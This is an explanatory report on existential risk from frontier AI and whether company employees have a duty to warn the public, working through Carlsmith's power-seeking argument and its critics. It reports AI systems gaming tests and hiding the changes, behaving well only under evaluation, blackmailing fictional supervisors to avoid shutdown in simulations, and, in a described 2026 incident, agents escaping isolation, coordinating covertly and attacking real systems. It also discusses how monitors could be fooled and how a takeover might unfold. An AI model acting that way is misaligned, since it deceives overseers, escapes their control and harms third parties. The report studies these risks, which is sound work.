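# Existential risk from frontier AI and the duties of the employees who build it

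## The question and the terms it needs

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some of their leaders and employees have said for years that the technology could lead to human extinction. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over this fear, the apparent contradiction became widely discussed. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people at the AI companies are building something they think could destroy the world. A second question is what these people owe everyone else, who would share the risk and had no say in it.

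NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gives three answers to the first question. Some builders think that the benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, justify the risk. Some think that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. And each company doubts its rivals' judgement, so it would rather build the technology first than let someone less careful do so. An individual engineer may also reason that everyone will probably die, but that one engineer's work hardly changes the odds and the money is extraordinary in the meantime. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes this reasoning without much sympathy. Critics, however, have often dismissed the dire predictions as a way to advertise powerful products or to invite regulation that suits the industry's leaders, as Ghaffary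 (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

None of this settles what an employee owes. Even if all the reasons for building are good, an employee might have learned something that a regulator needs to hear. And if the warnings are marketing, an employee who knows that has something to tell the public too.

### What the companies do and what their staff see

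Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies build these systems in stages. The longest and most expensive is pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from a vast amount of data. Developers then refine its abilities and behaviour in post-training. Staff test the model before the company sells access to it. Employees may use it for their own work well before it goes on sale. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) puts their lead over the public at weeks for unreleased models and months for early training data on future ones.

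Employees see different parts of a company's work depending on their jobs, and probably few see all of it. Research staff watch new abilities appear in training runs. The researcher who resigned in September, for example, had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Washington Times (2026). Safety staff test for dangerous abilities and look for ways around the company's safeguards, so they tend to be the first to learn which safeguards fail. Product staff know how customers use the system, what goes wrong after release and how much time a launch date leaves for testing.

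Outsiders see much less. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the facts that companies should report about the models they use internally. The list is also a rough guide to what the public often cannot find out. It includes how long models work without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it.

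### Catastrophic and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) shows that "existential catastrophe" takes some work to define. It can't simply mean human extinction, for two reasons. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count. And some futures in which humans survive seem about as bad, such as one in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.

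Most writers on the subject therefore use a broader definition. Nick Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risks* (2002) covers any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. Similarly, this report uses existential catastrophe to mean human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic risk means a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity could recover. Laws that use the term "catastrophic risk" set their own numerical thresholds, which can be far lower than the examples below might suggest.

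A pandemic that killed 50 million people, about six in every thousand now alive, would be among the worst events in history. Humanity could still recover, because the survivors could rebuild and their descendants could flourish. Human extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. Survival under a permanent loss of control is harder to classify. People go on living, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems determine what happens and nobody can reverse that. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* gives two versions from the debate: humans gradually cede control until they no longer understand where they are heading, or AI systems keep them much as humans keep pets. Both count as existential, even if nobody dies, because the loss of control is permanent.

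So neither the death toll nor the cause determines whether a catastrophe is existential. Greaves's examples include a pandemic after which a much smaller humanity survives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. That pandemic would be existential, unlike the one that kills 50 million.

A loss can still count as permanent when recovery is possible but very unlikely. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. It would be odd to withhold the word "existential" because of that 1%. She also points out that replacing humans with other beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are also intelligent and sentient. A reader who accepts this will classify some losses of control differently from one who cares specifically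 about humans.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this distinction puts the worst violence in history in a lesser category, because genocide destroys part of humanity and so is not an existential risk by definition. Bostrom did write that calling a global disaster endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. Still, the objection matters for the duties of employees. If an engineer learned that a product could help someone kill millions, the survival of billions would be a strange excuse for staying silent. In the argument about duty below, "catastrophe" therefore covers both kinds of disaster.

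### Terms for the technology and for belief

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A system that does not do so is misaligned.

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the term only for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from a passive one, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control erodes. Either form could be temporary, so a loss of control is not necessarily an existential catastrophe.

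A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same with less and less human work. Many people who expect superintelligence soon expect it to arrive by this process, but AI could in principle speed up AI research for years without producing a superintelligence.

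A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 50% that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain exactly as likely as no rain. The informal term p(doom) stands for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but speakers do not all mean the same event or the same period. One may mean extinction within ten years and another any very bad outcome at any time, so comparing their numbers reveals little about whether they disagree. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds that people inside a company can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm.

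### Four things a worried employee can do

The least dramatic course is to raise the concern internally, with a manager, a safety team or the board. The information then stays within the company, which decides what to do with it. Some firms have a formal process for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's policy, which lets employees report concerns about its AI safety framework anonymously and promises protection from retaliation.

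Disclosure means giving information or a warning about a risk to someone outside the company: a regulator, an independent body, the press or the public. These recipients differ a great deal. A confidential report to a regulator exposes far less than a document in a newspaper, and an argument that supports the one may not support the other. Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider of non-public information about serious wrongdoing or danger, usually without the organisation's permission. (Usage varies here. Bengio and colleagues also count reports to authorities within the organisation, and they speak of illegal or unethical activities, which leaves it unclear whether a danger that breaks no rule would qualify.)

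An employee can also protest publicly without secret information. In late July 2026, Ghaffary reports, more than 1,000 staff across the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow the pace of AI development. But the line between protest and disclosure is blurry. By the definition above, a current employee who writes that he and his colleagues fear for humanity's survival is both protesting and disclosing. He leaks nothing, but he tells the public what insiders believe, which it could not otherwise observe.

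Resigning withdraws the employee's labour. The researcher who resigned in September did so partly to avoid contributing to what he saw as a race between two companies, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An employee can resign without giving a reason, and many do. Resigning also ends the employee's access to new information and whatever influence the job gave. People often combine it with protest or disclosure, so the acts are easy to confuse, but an employee can have a reason to stop helping without having a reason to speak.

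### From the risk to a duty

The argument that employees of AI companies have a duty to warn the public can be stated as four premises and a conclusion. We will call it the risk-to-duty argument.

1. The work carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. The employee has relevant information or standing that outsiders lack.
3. Disclosure has a real chance of reducing the risk.
4. No stronger duty and no excessive cost stands against it.

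Conclusion: the employee ought to disclose.

Premise 1 could refer to the employee's own work or to the company's. Someone who maintains an AI company's billing system may do nothing dangerous herself while the company as a whole endangers millions. The company's work matters more for a duty to disclose, since a person can know of a danger without causing it. "Serious" also combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a critic can dispute either part. The next four sections test this premise by examining the argument that humans could lose control of advanced AI, the routes to catastrophe through misuse and concentrated power, experts' probability estimates, and their views on timing. Timing also matters for premise 3, because a warning has to arrive while someone can still act on it.

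Premise 2 mentions both information and standing because an insider can have one without the other. A junior tester may have an alarming result but no public reputation, and a famous scientist may command attention while knowing little that isn't already in print. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies had substantial non-public information about their systems' abilities, their protective measures and the level of risk, and only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. California's SB 53 now requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI and to submit quarterly summaries, as Charnock and colleagues note. Employees have less to add as companies are required to report more. The section on what employees know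 that the public does not covers how much they can still add.

Premise 3 requires that someone can act on the warning and that the warning does not make matters worse. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more transparency, caution that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own. Details of safeguards could also help people who want to get around them. Whether the premise holds may therefore depend on who receives the warning, a question covered in the section on when employees may or must disclose.

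That section is also the main test of premise 4. The competing duties include keeping promises of confidentiality, being loyal to colleagues and protecting information that others could use to cause harm. The burden of speaking out falls largely on the employee. The letter's signatories described broad confidentiality agreements and said that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. Legal protection is also uneven. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the models. The signatories wanted companies to leave employees free to warn. The risk-to-duty argument concludes that employees ought to use that freedom, which is a much stronger claim, because someone could accept that employees have a right to warn without accepting that they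 have a duty to.

Even if all four premises are true, the argument needs a moral principle to reach its conclusion. The principle is roughly that people who have a real chance of reducing a serious risk to others ought to do so if they can without excessive sacrifice or breaching a stronger duty. This seems modest when the danger is a cracked bridge, but it is less obvious when the danger is extinction, the probability is disputed and no comparable event has ever happened. The section on whether an uncertain risk of extinction creates a duty examines this step, and the final section brings together the findings on the four premises.

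The argument's conclusion covers only disclosure. It does not apply to an employee who has nothing new to tell, or nobody to tell who could act on it, because premise 2 or premise 3 fails. She may still worry about complicity, which is moral responsibility for a wrong because one contributed to it. That worry depends on what she does at work rather than on what she knows, and the section on whether to stay, protest or resign discusses it.

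## The argument that humans could lose control of advanced AI

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title they mean almost literally. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares expects that smarter-than-human AI built with something close to today's techniques would most likely kill everyone. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) makes much the same argument with far less confidence in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divides it into separate claims, so a reader who rejects the conclusion can look for the claim that fails. The argument, slightly rearranged, has six steps.

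1. Humans can build AI systems that plan and act better than humans do.
2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Current training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intend.
4. Many different goals would give a system a reason to gain resources and to prevent its own shutdown.
5. Humans fail to correct the problem in time.
6. The loss of control is permanent and amounts to an existential catastrophe.

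The first premise of the risk-to-duty argument requires only a serious risk, so these steps have to be likely enough in combination, but not certain.

### Building systems that outperform humans

The systems Carlsmith considers dangerous would beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world that includes what they could gain from having power over people. A chess program plans very well, but it doesn't fit this description because it models only the board.

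Physics gives some reason to think that such systems are possible. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and engineers can copy a program far more easily than a brain. These differences suggest that human ability isn't a natural limit, though they don't show how to build a machine that thinks better than a human.

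Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans facing a superintelligent AI to chimpanzees facing humans. Humans have nearly driven chimpanzees extinct without intending to, as UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren’t telling us* (2025) recounts, and a superintelligent AI would similarly be more powerful than humans. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence on how humans developed, while humans have a great deal of influence on the AI systems they build.

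Today's AI agents are ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that such agents can't become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are more uneven and limited than AI companies' announcements suggest. He does think the agents can cause a great deal of harm without being superintelligent.

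The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more generally to treating intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to machines. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any benchmark. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason for it to do so just below human ability.

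Alexander's reply weakens the idea that intelligence is too vague to compare. It doesn't show that current methods will take AI past human level, since the lack of a known limit is a weak reason to expect AI to reach any particular level. Newport's objection applies to only one design, so even if he is right, the first step could still come true through another design, probably later.

### The incentives to build and deploy them

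Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that plan, mainly because a system that can take a goal and work for days to complete it is more useful than one that only answers questions. Planning could also emerge as a by-product of making models more sophisticated, he argues. His main doubt is that collections of narrow, specialised tools might do most of the valuable work instead. Once planning systems exist, competition encourages companies to release them early, because the company that deploys a system collects the profits while everyone shares the risk, and a more cautious rival may fall behind.

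Newport thinks the commercial pressure is weaker than this. Millions of programmers use coding agents every day, and OpenAI recently examined tens of millions of records of such use and found no high-severity incidents. He worries instead about agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. He claims companies could stop developing these agents today with almost no effect on their projected revenue.

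Newport gives no figures for this, and the line between risky agents and useful products may be hard to draw in practice. Persistence is one of the traits that make unsupervised agents risky, but OpenAI's technical report on a hacking incident in July 2026 calls it valuable although it can amplify misalignment. Customers presumably don't want an agent that gives up at the first obstacle. Newport also complains that the companies are building the risky agents anyway, out of what he takes to be a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. The argument applies equally whether their motive is that belief or money. If he is right about the cost, though, avoiding the danger would cost less than most people who accept the argument assume.

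### How training can produce the wrong goals

To train a modern AI system, developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and have it attempt tasks. An automatic procedure then changes the numbers so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely next time. Developers don't write the system's goals into it line by line. In an interview with Persuasion, Soares describes such systems as grown, and thinks of them as more like a strange alien organism than a traditional computer program. Developers can see the scores, but they can't tell what the system is aiming at just by looking at the numbers.

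A score reflects only what the scoring can check. Suppose code earns full marks if it passes ten tests. Training might produce a system that tries to write working code, or one that tries to pass the tests by any available means. As long as working code is the only way to pass, both systems get the same scores and training can't distinguish them. But if the system that aims at passing finds a way to alter the tests, it will score higher on difficult problems, and training will strengthen its tendency to cheat. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

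AI systems have cheated on tasks in practice. Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's training runs in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software. The agent got hold of the original, which was supposed to stay hidden, and copied it. Because the answer was correct, the agent received a reward, which encouraged more behaviour of this kind. Soares gives a similar example from users, who have reported that an AI altered the tests instead of solving the problem, admitted the mistake when they complained, and then did it again while hiding the change. He concludes that the AI in some sense knows what its users want and does something else.

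Penalties for cheating only affect the cheating that someone detects. In a series of lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, reported that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. According to the published version, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), none of the available fixes is yet dependable. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a condition to Carlsmith's argument, which is that some systems will have situational awareness, meaning that they will know whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could behave well only during tests, so good test results would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

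The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to answer this argument by saying that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill everyone, and he doubted that it had any. He put this to Yudkowsky in an unpublished three-hour conversation in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that he had avoided thinking harder about the subject, partly because he feared the moral responsibilities he might discover. He has since read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and learned about some disturbing aspects of the July hacking incident. He now regards his old arguments as the sort that come to mind first and already have standard replies, but he remains far too uncertain to recommend any position.

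The standard reply is that Carlsmith's definition doesn't require feelings or desires. A system only has to choose actions because they lead to a certain outcome, and try other actions when the first ones fail. People who need to stop such a system face the same problem whether or not it feels anything.

Three biologists and AI scholars warned of "evolvable AI" and criticised the more reassuring account that the philosopher Maarten Boudry had published with Simon Friederich. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry still thinks that AI wants "nothing much". The dispute matters because natural selection favours whatever survives and copies itself. If AI systems evolved in this way, they could come to act to preserve themselves even if no developer intended it.

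There is also better news about training. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, believes that technical alignment research is going better than expected, though he still puts the probability of doom at 25%, according to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Carlsmith also thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. Yet Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Both views could be right, since the methods may keep improving for models whose work people can check but still fail once a system's work is beyond anyone's ability to check.

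### From a wrong goal to a struggle for power

Most wrong goals sound harmless, such as getting high test scores or increasing one company's profits. But a system with such a goal can usually achieve more with more money and computing power, and it can achieve nothing after someone shuts it down. So systems with very different goals may have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

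An AI system could harm people without hating them. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* summarises Soares's worry that an AI system could treat people as obstacles if they tried to limit its resources, change its goals or switch it off. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes MIRI's statement of the problem, which also allows for an AI destroying humanity as a side effect of something else it is doing. Carlsmith contrasts the danger from AI with a nuclear accident, where radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop people from cleaning it up.

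Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that intelligence brings a drive for power. He thinks people seek to dominate each other because of how humans evolved, and that a machine without that history need not share the urge. TVW, Washington State's public-affairs channel, reports that he considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and is more worried about a few companies or governments controlling AI. A disaster caused by that kind of control would be closer to deliberate misuse than to humans losing control of AI.

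LeCun seems right that power-seeking doesn't follow from intelligence alone, but the fourth step doesn't assume that it does. A courier who cares only about delivering a parcel still has a reason to stop someone towing the van. But a courier with one parcel and ten minutes left has little reason to take control of the city's roads. Systems with short tasks and modest goals might likewise gain little from power, and Carlsmith claims only that suitably strategic systems that plan in certain ways would have an incentive to seek it. It is unclear how many future systems will fit that description. TVW mentions simulations in which models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid shutdown, which shows that the behaviour can occur in an artificial setting but not how common it would be elsewhere.

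Carlsmith argues against another hope, that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that harming people is wrong. He imagines a program that tries to lose at chess. More intelligence would make the program better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to realise that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead.

### Why humans might not correct the problem in time

People usually respond to dangerous technology, and Carlsmith expects them to do the same with AI. He thinks early failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and even international bans. He points out that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that societies have avoided human cloning mostly for ethical reasons. So a series of increasingly serious failures needn't end in catastrophe.

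Recursive self-improvement could leave too little time to correct flaws in AI systems. Suppose engineers need six months to notice, understand and fix a flaw in a model. If a new generation of models arrives once a year, they can finish before the next one. But if AI systems do most of the research and a new generation arrives every month, the company will have built six more generations by the time the fix is ready, and the flawed models may have helped design all six. Faster progress also turns a small lead in time into a large lead in ability, so a single misaligned system could become much more capable than anything people might use to restrain it.

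Christiano thinks that developers would quite likely lose control of their systems at some point during a rapid version of this process, and he doubts that they could easily slow down once it had begun. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as worrying that if a company delayed deployment for safety reasons, the systems or the techniques for building them could leak or be stolen. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution during the process. Developers would then be relying on systems that might be misaligned to tell them how to align their successors, so someone would have to be able to check the answer.

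Attempts to correct AI systems can fail even without rapid progress. Safety measures that make a system slower or less capable put the companies that use them at a disadvantage, and Carlsmith doubts that every company will accept this. A system with long-term goals might also have a reason to behave well until it could no longer be caught, so failures could stay hidden after release. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* predicts some warning signs, but says that they could easily be confusing and ambiguous, and that companies would have strong incentives to keep going.

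The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a clever machine would quickly gain control, because they distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that institutions adopt new technology slowly, people can restrict what a system may do, and a brilliant plan still has to work in the physical world. Pinker's remark about observation and experiment supports this last point, since a superintelligent system couldn't simply deduce the results of a long laboratory experiment. An earlier paper, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), makes the related argument that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

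Carlsmith accepts much of this. He agrees that developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and time, and he sees a very big difference between an AI failure that costs a trillion dollars and one that disempowers humanity. But he notes that an AI system needn't do everything itself. It could pay, persuade or threaten people, and it could gain much of its power peacefully by selling useful services. Institutions can also remove some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor count on by handing over their work, as a company does when it lets AI systems run its finances because they do it better. Their objection therefore seems stronger against a sudden takeover than a gradual one.

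### Whether the loss would be permanent

Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems determine what happens on Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover might be impossible to reverse. Carlsmith mentions a system with so many backup copies that people would have to destroy every existing computer to delete them all. He also doubts that humans could share power with AI systems for long, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase their share.

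The Cyprus Mail column *Not AI doom* (2026) accepts that AI could cause smaller catastrophes but considers the risk of extinction "vanishingly small". The columnist recalls the scientist James Lovelock's remark that a few breeding pairs of humans would probably survive almost anything. That may well be true of a climate disaster, but it is less reassuring when the threat is an adversary that could look for the survivors. Even if a few breeding pairs did survive, it would still be an existential catastrophe if they lived under permanent AI control.

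A critic of this step could also use Greaves's point that replacing humans need not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously and thinks humans might eventually choose to share power with AI systems that deserve moral concern, but he worries about humans losing power without having chosen to.

### Five routes to extinction

People who accept that humans could lose control may still wonder how anyone would die. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, had already tried to answer this with the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by asking who, if anyone, intended to kill. They give one fictional scenario for each answer:

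- Nobody intends it. Robots acquire legal rights and come to dominate the economy and the electorate. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most people starve.
- States intend to kill enemies. Automated defence systems respond to each other's attacks until a local conflict becomes a global war.
- An institution intends it. A robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen.
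- Individuals intend it. Terrorist groups use simulated worlds to rehearse an attack on humanity.
- AI itself intends it. Two AI systems seize control, win a war with the help of human allies and later use the remaining people as raw material.

The categories are exhaustive, because either someone intended to kill or nobody did, so the classification is useful as a checklist. However, it does not indicate how likely any of the scenarios are. Some of the details are hard to take seriously, such as a social-media AI that sends a robot with a bag of cash to bribe an engineer.

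The scenario in which nobody intends to kill is perhaps the most important addition to the six steps. People make decisions that seem sensible at the time, and when they later object, they have already lost the economic and political power to change course. This requires no secret plan or sudden takeover. LeCun's doubts that AI would have a drive for power hardly affect this scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on superintelligent systems, so solving the problem they describe would not remove every danger in the list.

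### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each step, assuming the earlier ones were true. His steps differ slightly from the list at the start of this section. His third compares the difficulty of building safe and unsafe systems, and his fifth specifies that the loss of control is permanent. All concern what will happen by 2070.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Product so far |
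|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
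| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a risk of about 5%, but changing a single estimate can change it a lot. Someone much more pessimistic about training might raise the third step from 40% to 80%, which gives about 10%. Someone who trusts institutions to contain the damage might lower the fifth from 40% to 10%, which gives about 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

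Soares's claim is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, so a comparison with Carlsmith should treat the first two steps in the table as certain. Carlsmith's remaining numbers then give about 10%. This is far below Soares's "most likely", although the comparison is rough because Carlsmith's systems needn't be fully superintelligent. They disagree mainly about whether training will fail and whether humans could recover from the failure, rather than about whether the technology will arrive.

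In May 2022 Joe Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual steps. He has since joined Anthropic, as he mentioned in a December 2025 talk, so he now works for one of the companies whose technology he was assessing.

Multiplying probabilities this way can make a risk look too small. People tend to avoid assigning very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the result. They may also fail to imagine a world in which the earlier steps had come true. If companies had already released misaligned systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, that would be evidence that the world was bad at handling the problem. And the catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps were false, for example because a company released a dangerous system by accident. For this reason, Carlsmith treats his result as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking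 AI, given his numbers.

It can also make a risk look too large. A detailed story may seem more plausible than it should, and a short list of steps can leave out other conditions that have to hold. Carlsmith suspects that very specific visions of the future are generally wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about AI, which may have influenced his numbers. As a check, he reformulated the argument with three steps instead of six and again got about 5%, but he admits that he was used to the original version by then.

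Some critics think that assigning probabilities to these risks is misguided. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that AI researchers put probabilities on things for which they have no framework. Christiano, who is much more worried than Carlsmith was in 2021, agrees that there is no quantitative model and no comparable class of past events, so any figure is a subjective opinion. Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as very tentative, but he prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk" because two people can accept the same phrase while having very different probabilities in mind.

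### What happened when agents acted without authorisation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had disabled some safeguards to measure their full abilities and kept the AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out and, without being told to, attacked the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

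Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack over several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

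OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to solve the test by unintended means. The test made this more likely because 198 of its 898 tasks were practically impossible. Mint reports that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists reward hacking and difficult tasks without a safe exit among the causes. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that some agents refused certain tasks on ethical grounds, but others continued in their place.

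Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. Meta also disclosed an incident, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*.

These incidents are good evidence for the third step. Several companies trained models that did things nobody intended, even though each company had strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment. The OpenAI case also offers some support for the fourth step, because the agents sought access to other systems, and attacked another company in the process, merely as a means of getting a better result.

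They are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents weren't trying to gain lasting power, and the attack doesn't show that they could have kept it against people who were trying to stop them. Engadget describes the incident as a failure of safeguards in a research setting rather than a sign that AI is about to take over, and OpenAI says that the protections in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Christiano is more alarmed. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and didn't regard humans as obstacles. Those exceptions are large, because without that ambition and that view of humans there is no struggle for control of the kind that the fourth step describes.

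The evidence on correction is mixed. Staff noticed unauthorised activity in May and blocked it, but agents kept finding other ways to reach the internet. In early July their activity caused an outage, and the people who dealt with it didn't know about the message board. OpenAI now says early signs could have led to a faster response. This is roughly the confusion Cold Takes predicted, in which people respond to each problem without seeing how the problems are connected.

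Still, people found out what had happened and reacted. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world" and promised to isolate its tests better and monitor them more closely. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down or throttle their models. Carlsmith had expected such warnings, and they were one reason he thought humans might prevent trillion-dollar failures. But his estimate depended on an adequate response, and Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, before they need to.

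## Catastrophe through misuse and concentrated power

An AI system that follows instructions perfectly can still help cause a catastrophe if the wrong person gives the instructions. Axios points out that researchers who talk about "doom" often mean this kind of catastrophe as well as a loss of control. A terrorist could use AI to make a biological weapon, or hackers could use it to shut down essential services. A small group that controls the best systems could seize power. Even if nobody intends harm, people could hand over so much economic and political work to AI that their own wishes stop mattering.

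Better alignment would reduce only some of these risks. A developer whose model reliably does what the developer intends can make it refuse a terrorist's requests. But if the developer's own leaders want to seize power, an obedient model would help them do it.

### Biological weapons

For AI to lead to a biological catastrophe, someone has to want to kill a great many people, and AI has to help them choose, produce and release a pathogen. The outbreak then has to spread faster than anyone can contain it.

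Successful attacks with biological weapons are very rare. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have the necessary expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give the expertise to people who now have only the motive. He thinks there may be many of them, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one of them would use it.

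AI models already have much of the virology knowledge that could help a bioterrorist. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a test of 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who used AI scored 28%, more than the experts but only about half what the models scored alone, so access to a capable model doesn't automatically make a person as capable as the model. The test involves no laboratory work, and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says in the same article that putting genetic material into cells is far from enough to produce a deadly agent.

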